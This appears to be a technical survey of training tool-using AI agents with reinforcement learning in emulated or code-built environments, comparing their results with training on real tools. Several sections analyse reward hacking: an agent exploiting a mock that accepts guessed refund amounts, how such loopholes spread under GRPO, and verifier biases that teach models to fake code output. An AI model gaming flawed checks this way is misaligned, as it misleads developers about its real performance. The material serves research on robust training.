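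Optimisation inflates scores even when the copy's errors have no bias. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) calls this the simulation optimization bias. Suppose an agent can handle a refund in ten ways, each of which really works half the time. Random errors in the copy make each one appear to work either 40% or 60% of the time, with equal probability, so each estimate is right on average. Training picks the method that looks best, and with ten methods at least one almost always appears to work 60% of the time, which makes the agent's score in the copy ten points too high.

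Dann and colleagues propose building the copy to minimise its largest error under any policy, instead of its average error:

min over copies, max over policies | V(policy, real) − V(policy, copy) |

where V is the expected reward. They prove that the search for the worst policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the copy's estimated error at each step. A developer could therefore train one agent to look for flaws before training another to do the task. On simulated control tasks, their method cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter most to the agent. It needs data from the real system to know where the copy is wrong, so it is of little use to a developer who has no access to the real service.

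### How soon a run finds a flaw

Suppose in one rollout in 10,000 the agent guesses an amount, the mock accepts it and the verifier gives the full reward. The largest run by Wang and colleagues had up to 98,304 rollouts, so at a constant rate the agent would hit the flaw about ten times, with a chance above 99.99% of hitting it at least once. A developer who tests the mock with 1,000 rollouts before training has only about a 10% chance of triggering the flaw. A 99% chance would take about 46,000 rollouts, nearly half as many as the run itself.

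The agent finds the flaw sooner when throughput is higher. At 1,024 rollouts every ten minutes, it first finds the flaw after 98 minutes on average. At ten times that rate, it takes less than ten minutes.

The rate at which rollouts hit a flaw rises during training, because each rewarded hit makes the next more likely. A rollout that succeeds through the flaw gets an advantage of +3.9 if it is the only success in a group of 16, but only +0.9 if eight others succeed without the flaw. A flaw therefore spreads fastest on tasks that the agent cannot yet do.

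Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe GRPO as a kind of natural selection, in which behavior with an above-average reward becomes more common. When the reward has no random errors, the share q of rewarded behavior on a task changes at the rate

dq/dt = η × (q(1 − q))^(3/2)

where η is the learning rate. The same equation should apply to a loophole that always pays on a task where nothing else does. A loophole that starts in one rollout in 10,000 then takes about ten times as long to reach half of all rollouts as one that starts in one in 100. A share of exactly zero stays at zero, so the agent can't learn a loophole that it never tries.

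This model treats each task separately, whereas a language model can carry a trick from one task to another. In the run by Wang and colleagues, the language model would have to do so, because 3,315 tasks shared 6,144 places and each task came up only about twice. A flaw in just one of the 526 environments could appear in only about 187 rollouts. A flaw shared by many environments, such as a check that the generator left out of hundreds of shops or a weakness in the judge that scores all of them, could appear throughout the run.

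### Fixed flaws and random errors

The mock accepts a guessed amount every time, so the agent can reliably learn to exploit the flaw. That consistency also lets the developer replay the call, add the missing check and know that the flaw is gone from every later rollout.

An emulator's random errors are harder for the agent to learn and harder to repair. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group issue the correct $40 refund, and the emulator invents a payment failure in two of them. If the judge accepts the emulator's output as true, 14 rollouts get an advantage of +0.4 and two get −2.6, although the agent did the same thing in all of them. Over many groups these errors in the advantage cancel out, because the invented failures fall on different rollouts each time. The agent still learns the correct behavior, but more slowly.

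Rad and colleagues work out when this holds. Let TPR be the probability that a correct rollout earns the reward, and FPR the probability that an incorrect one does. If the errors are random, a correct rollout has an average lead in advantage over an incorrect one of

(TPR − FPR) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as TPR is higher than FPR, their model predicts that the agent ends up as good as it would with perfect rewards, only later. If FPR is higher, the agent gets worse. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with GRPO, accuracy rose or fell as predicted. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds a correction that estimates the two error rates from a small set of checked examples. It also needs rewards that are more often right than misleading.

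A consistent bias has a different effect. Suppose the emulator approves guessed refunds 70% of the time, while the real shop would reject them all. Individual replies are unpredictable, but guessing gets an average reward of 0.7, which is more than any honest method that works less than 70% of the time. GRPO then favors guessing just as it would with the mock's flaw, though the habit spreads more slowly. The bias is also harder to repair because there is no line of code to fix. A developer can change the emulator's prompt but must repeat the call many times to see whether the approval rate has fallen. Storing and reusing replies makes an emulator repeatable, but any stored error then recurs whenever that reply is reused.

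Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted random or consistent errors in a verifier for arithmetic problems and trained models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters. Random errors only delayed learning. Consistent errors that rewarded every answer containing a certain word did lasting damage. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to otherwise sound working, and their accuracy levelled off below that of a normal run. When the word was "python", they wrote something like code, made up its output, and ended with almost no correct answers.

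The outcome depended on how often the model initially showed the rewarded habit and whether that habit accompanied correct work. For a refund agent, sending a polite confirmation message is probably like the "Certainly" habit, while guessing an amount is closer to the "python" habit.

In the same experiments, a verifier's average error rate was a poor guide to how well models trained with it. When one verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, accuracy levelled off early. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing them on one side only. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse because it pushed all their answers in one direction. Wrong rejections did much less harm. Even when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.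 These results come from arithmetic tasks with planted errors, and real verifiers may have several weaknesses at once.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for emulators. They trained agents that write machine-learning code, and had a language model predict each program's score instead of running it. They treat the predicted score as the true score plus a bias and random noise. In their bound on how far the agent ends up from the best possible score, smaller training steps shrink the noise term, but neither smaller steps nor longer training reduces the bias term.

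To correct for this, they run about 10% of the groups for real, fit a curve that converts predicted scores to real ones, and give the real results more weight. On unseen tasks from machine-learning competitions, their 9-billion-parameter agent reached an average leaderboard percentile of 18.8 after training on real execution (1,174 GPU-hours), 16.1 on predictions alone (330 GPU-hours) and 21.6 with the corrections (349 GPU-hours). Correcting the bias helped more than reducing the noise, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't explain why the corrected run beat real execution, and some of that lead may be due to chance.

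The correction also can't reverse the order of two scores, because the fitted curve never falls. If the model scores a guessed refund above a correct one, the curve can at best make them equal. Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, using a perfect verifier at some training steps. Using it at one step in ten was mostly enough where accuracy had levelled off, but they needed it at every second step where accuracy had collapsed.

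### When varying the copy helps

Training on many imperfect copies can be an advantage if the copies differ. Robotics researchers call this domain randomization. They change the friction, weights and other properties of a simulator from one attempt to the next, so that the controller can't depend on any single version. Muratore and colleagues trained controllers for two balancing machines entirely in randomized simulators, and the controllers then worked on the real machines without further training. A developer of mock shops could vary the refund limit, the error messages and the field names, so that the agent has to read the replies. The gains from variety that He and colleagues measured fit this idea, though the researchers didn't test it directly.

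Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that domain randomization works if the real system is among the copies or close to some of them, and the agent can remember what has happened during the attempt and recover from any mistake. Under these conditions, the agent's loss grows more slowly than the length of the task. If mistakes can be permanent, the loss can grow in proportion to the length, which is the worst possible rate.

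The theory's conditions are more useful than its numbers. With ten copies, and leaving out constants, the general bound for a 50-call task is over 550 points, when the maximum possible is 50. The bound becomes informative only once tasks reach nearly 12,000 calls.

Tool-using agents meet these conditions only sometimes. An agent can repeat a failed search, but it may not be able to recover $400 it has paid out. Memory depends on the training setup. Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last three turns, so an agent that discovers a shop's refund limit on turn 2 can't see it on turn 10. In Chen and colleagues' proof, the copy changes between attempts but stays the same within each one, and emulators don't do this automatically. If an emulator changes its rules from call to call, the agent has nothing stable to discover.

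Covering the real system with random variation is also difficult. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that uniform random choices have an exponentially small chance of landing near the real system when many properties can vary. A shop with 20 yes-or-no rules has about a million possible versions, and 526 random shops have a 0.05% chance of including any particular one. The agent may not need an exact match if one habit, such as checking the order total first, works in every version. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies a more targeted method, which fits the range of variation to data already recorded from the real system, such as a shop's log of refund requests and errors.

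Varying the shops can also reduce the average reward from a loophole. If only one shop in ten accepts whatever amount it is given, a single guess earns 0.1 on average. But an agent that can try again might learn to guess first and look up the amount only after a rejection. Varying the shops also doesn't help with a flaw they all share, such as a check their generator always leaves out.

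## Experiments that compare emulated tools with real ones

A direct test of whether an emulator can replace real tools would train two copies of an agent on the same tasks with the same verifier, one with real tools and one with emulated tools, then test both on real tools. The experiments below come close to this, but in most of them the emulator also wrote clearer error messages, adjusted the difficulty or set the reward. Agents trained on emulators usually matched those trained on real tools or beat them by a few points. Theory gives no reason to expect an imperfect copy to beat the original, so these extra differences matter when interpreting the results.

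### Office software

Li, Inan and colleagues tested o4-mini as a tool emulator on OfficeBench, a set of tasks with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. They first fine-tuned their agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate 30,000 synthetic rollouts. They then trained it with GRPO for 64 steps on tasks that need only one application, with either OfficeBench's own software or o4-mini responding to its tool calls. The test tasks need two or three applications.

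| | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| After practice on the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| After practice on the emulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Most of these percentages fit a test of 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks. If that was the test, the emulator-trained agent solved 33 and 19 of them and the other agent solved 31 and about 16, a lead of roughly five tasks out of 106. Chance could easily produce this lead, which is less than five percentage points, because the standard error of a difference between two scores on 106 tasks is up to seven points. Practice on the real software also helped the agent very little, adding only about two solved tasks.

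Differences in error messages may explain some of the lead. When the agent makes a mistake in OfficeBench, the software returns a short, fixed failure message. In an example from Li and colleagues, o4-mini instead returned an explanation that a calendar entry overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected the entry and earned the reward. Such hints matter because the agent learns nothing under GRPO from a group in which every rollout fails. But a developer could add the same explanation to the real software with a few lines of code, so the example supports writing better error messages more than it supports using emulators.

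The reward also differed, since o4-mini supplied it in the emulated runs. If o4-mini passed slightly more attempts than OfficeBench's own checks would have, the agent would have had more successes to learn from early on.

Li and colleagues also compared the two kinds of data without reinforcement learning, by having agents imitate equal numbers of real and emulated rollouts. Results were about the same on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a test that includes web shopping and operating-system tasks, but emulated rollouts worked better on customer-service tasks. The emulator's main advantage was that it could produce many more rollouts. An agent that imitated 76 real rollouts solved 35.3% of the two-application tasks, while one that imitated 30,000 emulated rollouts solved 57.8%.

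### Search engines

Search is the easiest tool to emulate, because the agent only reads and there is no database to keep consistent. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer factual questions by searching, with either Google or a language model returning the results. They first trained the language model to imitate real Google results. For each query, it writes five documents of about 30 words each. Its prompt contains the question, the correct answer and the word "useful" or "noisy", which determines whether the documents should help.

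The single word in the prompt lets them make the task harder as training goes on. The probability of noisy documents at step i of m is

p = p_start + (p_end − p_start) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

Halfway through training, the probability has made only a third of its total change, so most of the increase in difficulty comes in the second half.

All agents used Google in the final tests, which covered seven sets of questions. For all six models compared, the version trained on the emulator scored higher than the version trained on Google, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model averaged 40.9% accuracy after training on the emulator and 39.5% after training on Google. Any one of these leads could be luck, but luck is less likely to explain all six. The choice of learning algorithm mattered about as much as the choice of tools. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent reached 34.5% after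 emulator training with REINFORCE, an older method than GRPO, compared with 33.2% after emulator training with GRPO and 32.8% after training on Google.

The emulator's quality also mattered. The same agent scored 30.5% with a 3-billion-parameter emulator, 33.5% with one of 7 billion and 34.5% with one of 14 billion, so only the two larger emulators beat Google. With a 14-billion-parameter emulator that had not learned to imitate Google's results, it scored only 31.5%.

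The rising difficulty accounts for most of the lead. When the researchers fixed the probability of noisy documents at one half throughout training, the Qwen agent's accuracy fell to 32.6%, slightly below the Google-trained agent. A Llama agent of the same size still led, but its lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.6. Sun, Qiao and colleagues suggest that Google's results are sometimes too poor for an agent to learn from early in training and too good to challenge it once it is skilled.

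Sun, Qiao and colleagues judge the emulator to be cheaper than Google, whose results they buy through a commercial service, because training can take hundreds of thousands of searches. But the emulator occupied four of the eight GPUs in their experiments. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate used earlier in the cost estimates, those four GPUs cost $10 an hour however many searches the agent makes. If a search cost one cent, an illustrative price, the emulator would be cheaper above 1,000 searches an hour. A busy training run easily exceeds that, but a small one that spends most of its time updating the agent might not.

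#### Invented worlds

An emulator of Google can teach an agent false facts, because it makes up plausible documents about real people and places. An agent may also already know the answer and so never learn to search. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, avoids both problems by using invented worlds. The team used a 397-billion-parameter emulator that it had trained on recorded rollouts from real environments.

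It built 1,000 invented worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows. One has a ranking of smartphones in 2029, with real brands but fictional models. A program queries the database for a correct answer, and a language model writes a question to match. The emulator then acts as the search engine for that world and writes results and web pages that fit its facts. Automatic checks confirm that a real search can't find the invented facts.

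The emulator also follows instructions to write snippets (the short extracts on a results page) that "tease information without fully answering" and to mix relevant hits with background material on each page. To get a complete answer, the agent has to open pages with a separate extraction tool.

The team tested the agents on WideSearch, 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with information from the real web. The score is item F1, which combines the share of the agent's cells that are correct with the share of the required cells that it found. A 35-billion-parameter agent started at 34.0 and, over the first 60 training steps, reached 50.3 with the emulator and 45.6 with a live search engine. Another agent, the same size as the emulator, went from 70.1 to 74.0 with emulated search, but the team gives no live comparison for it.

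Both agents cut their searches from about 5 to about 3.5 per rollout, but they differed in page extractions. The emulator-trained agent increased its extractions from 2.5 to 4.0, while the agent trained on real tools reduced them to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information. In total, the emulator-trained agent made about 7.5 calls per rollout and the other about 5.

Whether an agent should open pages depends on the task. Opening a page wastes time when the snippet already has the answer, and a developer who pays for each extraction might prefer the agent trained on live search. WideSearch rewards complete tables, so opening pages helps there. The instruction to the emulator therefore directed practice toward a skill that improves scores on this test.

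This experiment can't separate the emulator's effect from that instruction's, because the team never ran emulated search without the instruction. The team also didn't shorten the live engine's snippets, though doing so would take little more than a short program between the engine and the agent. The emulated and live searches probably used different questions too, since no real search engine can answer questions about an invented world.

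### Control instructions and the starting state

For tools that store information, such as databases, file systems and GitHub, the Qwen Team did test emulation with and without control instructions. It began with rollouts in which strong agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, had solved tasks on real tool servers, and kept only those that passed automatic checks. From each one it wrote a prompt for the emulator in three parts:

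- the starting state, which covers the available tools and how the server is set up
- a summary of what the agent can't see, such as database contents, permissions and which services are working
- the control instructions, which specify how to reply at each turn, which errors to inject, which results to hold back and what the final state must be for the task to count as done

In the lamp example, the summary would record that order 1042 came to $40, so the emulator could reject a $400 refund. The control instructions might require get_order to time out on the first attempt, or a customer's orders to arrive in two pages, so that an agent that reads only the first page misses the lamp.

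The agents then took two tests with real tools, Tool Decathlon and MCPMark, which has 127 tasks on tools such as file systems, Notion and Postgres.

| | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Emulator without control instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Emulator with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

The Tool Decathlon scores correspond to 35, 34 and 39 tasks out of 108. Without control instructions, the score therefore drops by a single task, while the MCPMark score rises slightly. These results fit a small benefit from emulated training without control instructions as well as they fit the Qwen Team's conclusion that such training doesn't work for these tools. The gain with control instructions is more convincing because it is about 15 extra tasks on MCPMark.

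The team attributes the weak result without instructions to the emulator having too little information to reply faithfully, which is an argument for realism. But the instructions added deliberate difficulties as well as information, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. It also didn't include an agent trained on the real tools, so it compares one kind of emulation with another.

A separate experiment shows more clearly that the quality of the emulator matters. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for personal agents that handle jobs such as scheduling and sorting email. The Qwen Team used a small set of real OpenClaw rollouts to make 4,000 emulated environments, each with a starting state that lists the installed applications, files and accounts. It then trained the same agent with two emulators. With the team's own emulator, the agent improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test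 of such tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model that was not specially trained as an emulator and scores lower on the team's fidelity test, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8, little changed from before training.

The team's report stresses that a detailed starting state is essential. If the emulator's prompt includes one, the emulator doesn't have to invent the facts that decide whether the agent succeeds, though it still has to remember later changes.

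Predicting tool replies can also be useful practice for the agent itself. The Qwen Team trained a copy of its 35-billion-parameter agent to predict what real environments would return, without letting it call any tools. Its WideSearch score rose from 33.4 to 46.2, a gain of 12.8 points, compared with about 16 points when the agent practised with the emulator. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 33.3 to 39.6.

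### Emulated practice followed by real practice

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. Its emulator, DreamGym, is the one whose price and discount appeared in the cost estimates. DreamGym is built around an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on recorded real rollouts, each with an explanation of why the environment reacted as it did. For each action the agent takes, the model looks up similar past cases, reasons about the consequences, and writes the next state and the reward.

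DreamGym also creates new tasks by writing harder variations of existing ones. It chooses tasks that the agent solves in some rollouts but not in others, because rewards vary most on these.

The researchers trained three agents of 3 to 8 billion parameters with two algorithms, GRPO and PPO. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online store; ALFWorld, a text game about household chores; and WebArena, the set of self-hosted websites. The table gives the average success rate over the six combinations of agent and algorithm.

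| | Real environment, 80,000 steps | DreamGym only | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

Agents trained only with emulated tools did worse than agents trained only with real ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. The gap was larger on ALFWorld, perhaps because agents there move objects around a house and the emulator has to keep track of where everything is. Agents that trained with emulated tools and then briefly with real ones did better than agents trained only with real ones in 9 of the 12 comparisons. This is probably the paper's most useful result for developers who have access to the real tools.

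The count of real steps leaves out the recordings used to train the emulator, which were 3,600 rollouts for WebShop (about 36,000 steps, at the paper's figure of roughly ten per rollout) and 5,200 rollouts for ALFWorld. Counting them, the mixed runs used about half as much real data as the real runs on WebShop, and about 70% as much on ALFWorld. But the recordings can be reused for any number of agents, and many were already public. The emulator could also be trained on less data, since 10,000 recorded steps were enough for agents to exceed 50% on WebShop.

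The WebArena result says more about infrastructure than about fidelity. Chen, Zhao and colleagues could run only four servers, so at most four rollouts could go on at once. Some rollouts failed to execute, WebArena's checker misjudged others, and the researchers trained on all of them anyway. Real tools that a team can't run at scale may be worse than emulated ones, which is a good reason to use an emulator but no evidence that it is accurate. (At one point the paper puts the success of DreamGym's agents on WebArena above 30%, but its own table has 9% to 15%.)

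The paper also proves a bound on how much of the improvement carries over. If an agent's policy changes while it trains in the emulator, then

real improvement ≥ emulated improvement − update penalty − 2 × (ε_R/(1 − γ) + 2γ × R_max × ε_P/(1 − γ)²)

ε_R is the emulator's largest error in the reward, ε_P is the largest probability it assigns to the wrong next state, and R_max is the largest reward for a step. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The update penalty grows with the size of the policy change.

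With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the total reward cannot exceed 10. If the rewards are perfect but 1% of the replies are wrong, the last term is 3.6, so the agent's total reward in the emulator would have to rise by more than a third of the maximum before the bound guaranteed any improvement with the real tools. If 3% of the replies are wrong, the term is 10.8, which is more than the maximum, so the bound cannot guarantee any improvement.

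Chen, Zhao and colleagues take the bound to mean that an emulator needs only correct rewards and plausible state changes, not a detailed copy of the original. That is partly right, because the state in the bound is a simplified description that can leave out details such as page layout. But ε_P still measures the largest gap between the emulator's next state and the real one. The researchers write that both errors can be very small in practice. They checked quality by having GPT-4o grade 100 sampled rollouts, which can't establish the worst-case error.

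### Predicting the results of slow programs

Some tools are slow because they do real work, such as running machine-learning programs. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, a language model predicted each program's score. This experiment is the nearest thing to a clean comparison because the tasks, agent and training settings stayed the same. The predictor was also an unchanged copy of the model that the agent started from, so it could not pass on a stronger model's knowledge.

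Predictions alone did worse than real execution in all four comparisons, which covered agents of 4 and 9 billion parameters and two sets of tasks. The gaps were 2.3 to 3.2 percentile points on competition leaderboards. Mixing in some real scores without the corrections did not close the gap. With this mix, the 9-billion-parameter agent reached 16.8 on the machine-learning competitions, against 18.8 with full execution. The agents did better than with full execution in all four comparisons only when both corrections were used.

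Yang and colleagues also tried the method on a robot arm in a physics simulator. The arm's controller succeeded in 38.3% of attempts after training on real outcomes, 39.2% after training on predictions and 41.2% after training on both. The predictions had the advantage of giving the controller more detailed feedback. The simulator reported only whether each attempt had succeeded, while the predictor estimated progress at eight moments during it.

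*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) emulates only part of a coding agent's environment. An ordinary sandbox handles opening, searching and editing files exactly, since these steps take almost no computing. A language model predicts the output when the agent runs a program or a test, and a second model predicts the final test report. Both models were trained on recorded runs in real containers. Their prompts also contain the correct fix for the bug, which the agent never sees.

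With this setup, a 32-billion-parameter agent went from solving 6.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a refined version of SWE-bench, to 52.0% after imitation and 55.0% after reinforcement learning. The researchers judge these results to be as good as those from training with real execution, or better.

### An emulator no stronger than the agent

Most of these emulators are larger than the agents they train, or were trained on a great deal of real data. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, TRUSTEE, that uses neither a larger model nor much real data. The openly available Qwen3-8B writes the tasks, plays the customer, answers the tool calls and judges the result. The only outside material is a list of tool descriptions from a public marketplace.

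TRUSTEE has a difficulty level from 1 to 100. Rewards are −1, 0 or 1. The level rises by 3 when the average reward in a batch exceeds 0.5 and falls by 3 when the average is below 0. Higher levels bring more tools, longer conversations, vaguer customers, shorter instructions to the agent and a stricter judge.

When the agent was also Qwen3-8B, its score on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling, rose from 39.9% to 46.4%. On the three customer-service domains of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, it solved about six more tasks out of 278 in total. So a model can improve by practising against a copy of itself, though mostly on tests that resemble its practice.

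No agent in this experiment trained on real tools. The closest competitors used environments in generated code. One of them, EnvScaler, reached 44.5% on the multi-turn test but needed 170 hours of training, compared with 30 for TRUSTEE. Tang and colleagues also reran the method of Li, Inan and colleagues with the same agent. It raised the success rate on airline tasks from 24% to 38% but cut the multi-turn score from 39.9% to 2.0%. A rerun by a competing team may not show the method at its best, but the result suggests that practice in one emulated setting can damage skills an agent already has.

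Adjustable difficulty accounted for most of the improvement here too. With difficulty fixed at its maximum, the multi-turn score was 41.5%, only 1.6 points higher than before training. With only the number of tools fixed at its maximum, it was 27.4%, far below the untrained agent's score.

The judge was weak but good enough to learn from. Tang and colleagues tested it on 410 rollouts, most of which they knew to be right or wrong. It accepted 93% of the correct ones, and its other scores imply that it accepted about 16% of the incorrect ones. According to Rad and colleagues' theory, an agent can still learn from such a judge, but more slowly, as long as its mistakes are random.

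### Realism or better practice

Two of the teams ran their emulators with and without the adjusted difficulty and also trained agents on real tools. Their results are the most direct evidence on where the gains come from:

| | Real tools | Emulator with adjusted difficulty | Emulator without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Qiao and colleagues, Qwen agent | 32.8% | 34.5% | 32.6% |
| Same, Llama agent | 34.2% | 36.1% | 34.8% |
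| Chen, Zhao and colleagues, WebShop | 65.0% | 63.9% | 57.3% |
| Same, WebArena | 7.3% | 13.3% | 7.3% |

For DreamGym, "without it" means without the invented tasks, and the figures for real tools come from the agents whose full-system scores match. In three of the four rows, the emulator without adjusted difficulty did no better than real tools. Yang and colleagues' predictions, which changed neither the tasks nor their difficulty, also fell short until they were corrected using real runs. Replacing the tools with an emulator and changing nothing else therefore seems to lower performance slightly, as the theory predicts, but better-targeted practice more than makes up for the loss.

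Realism still matters, up to a point. Agents learned more from emulators trained on real replies than from general models given only a prompt, both in search and on OpenClaw. Removing the reasoning step from DreamGym's emulator, which made its replies shallower and less factual, cut WebShop success from 63.9% to 55.8%. Tang and colleagues give a weather tool as an example of harmless errors. An agent has to learn to choose the right tool and pass the right city and date, which it can do even if the temperature in the reply is wrong.

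Many of these emulators also had information that a general-purpose copy of the tool would lack. The search prompts contained the correct answer, the coding prompts contained the correct fix, and the Qwen Team's control instructions included the final state that counted as success. With that information, an emulator can be accurate on the few replies that decide a task, even if it makes up the rest. When Tang and colleagues hid the customer's goal from their emulator, the multi-turn score fell from 46.4% to 43.0%. But this approach requires a correct solution for every training task, and the emulator has to avoid revealing it to the agent.

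The missing experiment would give the agent with real tools the same help. OfficeBench could return fuller error messages. A program could remove the answers from Google's snippets or mix in irrelevant pages, a few at first and more later. A training system could choose the tasks with the most varied rewards from any existing list. If real tools with these changes did as well as the emulators, the remaining reasons to use emulation would be cost and availability.

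New tasks are harder to create with real tools because each task needs matching data. For example, an agent practising refunds on split payments in a real shop system needs orders paid for with two methods, and someone has to create those orders. An emulator can generate the order along with the task.

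## Experiments that compare code-built environments with emulated ones

Wang and colleagues tested how much a mock's stored state matters by training some agents on their generated code mocks and others on GPT-5 emulating the same tools. The agents trained on the mocks scored higher overall on every test. They credit the mocks' consistent state, but their results support a difference in the reward as the explanation at least as strongly.

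### How Agent World Model builds a shop

Their pipeline, AWM, works backwards from what users want to do. GPT-5 does the writing at each stage:

1. It expands the list of website names into descriptions of apps. A filter keeps apps in which people create, read, update and delete records, so a shop passes and a news site fails. Another removes near-duplicates.
2. It writes ten tasks per app, each a single sentence with every detail the agent needs, such as the order number and the amount. The tasks assume that the user has already logged in.
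3. It designs a database with only the tables that those tasks require, 18.5 on average.
4. It adds sample records that make each task possible. A refund task, for example, needs a paid order.
5. It specifies the tools and then writes their code. When it skipped the specification, environments with more than 30 tools often had inconsistent interfaces.
6. It writes each task's verification code, along with written criteria for success and failure.

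The system runs the database, the sample data and the tool code as it builds the environment. When something fails, another model call briefly summarizes the error before GPT-5 repairs it. Between 87% and 88% of attempts succeed. For the tool code, success means that the server starts, passes a health check and lists its tools.

Working backwards from the tasks also limits what the mock contains. If none of a shop's ten tasks involves a partial refund, nothing requires the pipeline to build a record of how much can still be refunded.

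### Same tasks and tools, different replies

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 agents of three sizes and tested them on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCLv3), τ²-bench and MCP-Universe. MCP-Universe covers tasks such as navigation, financial analysis and web search, using real servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The last column of the table shows a variant in which the judge was given the transcript but not the database.

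| Test | Agent size | Before training | Emulated tools | Code-built tools | Code-built tools, judge without database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.92 | 55.52 | 64.50 | 51.92 |
| | 8B | 53.83 | 52.53 | 65.94 | 55.46 |
| | 14B | 61.25 | 67.68 | 70.18 | 65.44 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.83 | 13.67 | 22.57 | 15.65 |
| | 8B | 26.44 | 31.30 | 33.45 | 26.44 |
| | 14B | 36.69 | 31.39 | 39.03 | 31.03 |
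| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.15 | 6.15 | 6.70 | 6.70 |
| | 8B | 6.70 | 6.15 | 11.17 | 10.62 |
| | 14B | 8.38 | 10.62 | 12.29 | 10.62 |

Training in emulated environments made the agent worse in four of the nine rows, while training in code-built environments with the full judge improved it in all nine.

The MCP-Universe results are the most relevant to real services, but they involve few tasks. The percentages fit a test of 179 tasks, of which the 8B agent solved 20 after training on code and 11 after training on the emulator. That nine-task lead is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be luck. It also came entirely from financial analysis, where the agent solved 14 and 4 of 40 tasks, respectively.

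Agents trained in emulated environments scored higher in some of the narrower categories. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the 8B agent scored 29.17% after emulated training and 23.47% after training in code-built environments. On BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks, the 14B agent scored 52.38% and 51.88%, respectively. The two larger agents also did slightly better at web search after emulated training, which fits the expectation that search is easier to emulate than to code.

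The 14B results need particular caution because this agent trained for only 32 steps. Its lead over the emulator-trained agent on BFCLv3 was 2.5 points, compared with 13.4 points at 8B. The lead may have shrunk because larger models gain less from consistent tools, or because the run was too short.

### Consistent state or a better reward

On BFCLv3, the agent trained in code-built environments had its largest lead on single-turn tasks, where it only has to write the right call. At 8B, it led by 24.1 and 13.0 points in the two single-turn categories and by 3.1 points in the multi-turn one. If consistent state explained the advantage, the lead should be largest on tasks where later calls depend on earlier ones. Results on τ²-bench, where the agent has to keep track of orders and accounts, give this explanation more support, with leads of 8.9, 2.2 and 7.6 points for the three model sizes.

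In the last column of the table, Wang and colleagues kept the code-built tools but hid the database changes from the judge, and most of the advantage disappeared. Agents trained this way did better than the emulator-trained ones in four rows, worse in four and the same in one. So the database seems to have helped mainly by giving the judge something to check.

In one of their examples, an agent created a duplicate calendar event after a tool error and added a session to the duplicate. Every later call succeeded, so a judge that saw only the transcript could easily have passed the rollout. The database showed that the original event had not changed.

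The database check alone was not enough either. Wang and colleagues describe the transcript-only judge as the weakest of their three verifiers, but it beat a code-only verifier in six of the nine rows. In one case, the code would have failed an agent because the database looked the same before and after the rollout, although the transcript showed that the agent had done what the user asked.

The emulated runs may also have differed in other ways. The description of this baseline covers the model, the tasks and the tools, but omits whether GPT-5 saw the sample records, how the judge scored the emulated rollouts, and how many steps the agents trained for. An emulator that had to invent every order would be a weak baseline, since the Qwen Team found that a detailed starting state was essential. In the cleanest test, GPT-5 would get the same starting records and write out the changed records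 after each call, and the same judge would see those changes.

### EnvScaler and the format of the test

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest alternative to AWM. It starts from existing collections of tool-use tasks and has a language model infer what kind of app each task needs. The model then plans the app's records, rules and tools and writes them as a Python program.

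EnvScaler tests this code much more rigorously than AWM does. One model, which cannot see the code, sends 100 calls, including deliberately invalid ones such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another model reads the code, the reply and the change in state, and checks whether the tool behaved correctly. EnvScaler discards environments that pass fewer than 85% of these checks, which left 191. This testing accounts for three-quarters of the cost of building each environment.

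The reward is also different. For each task, a model writes a checklist of conditions and a function to test each one on the final state. An agent that meets three of four conditions earns 0.75, whereas AWM gives 0.1 for partial progress.

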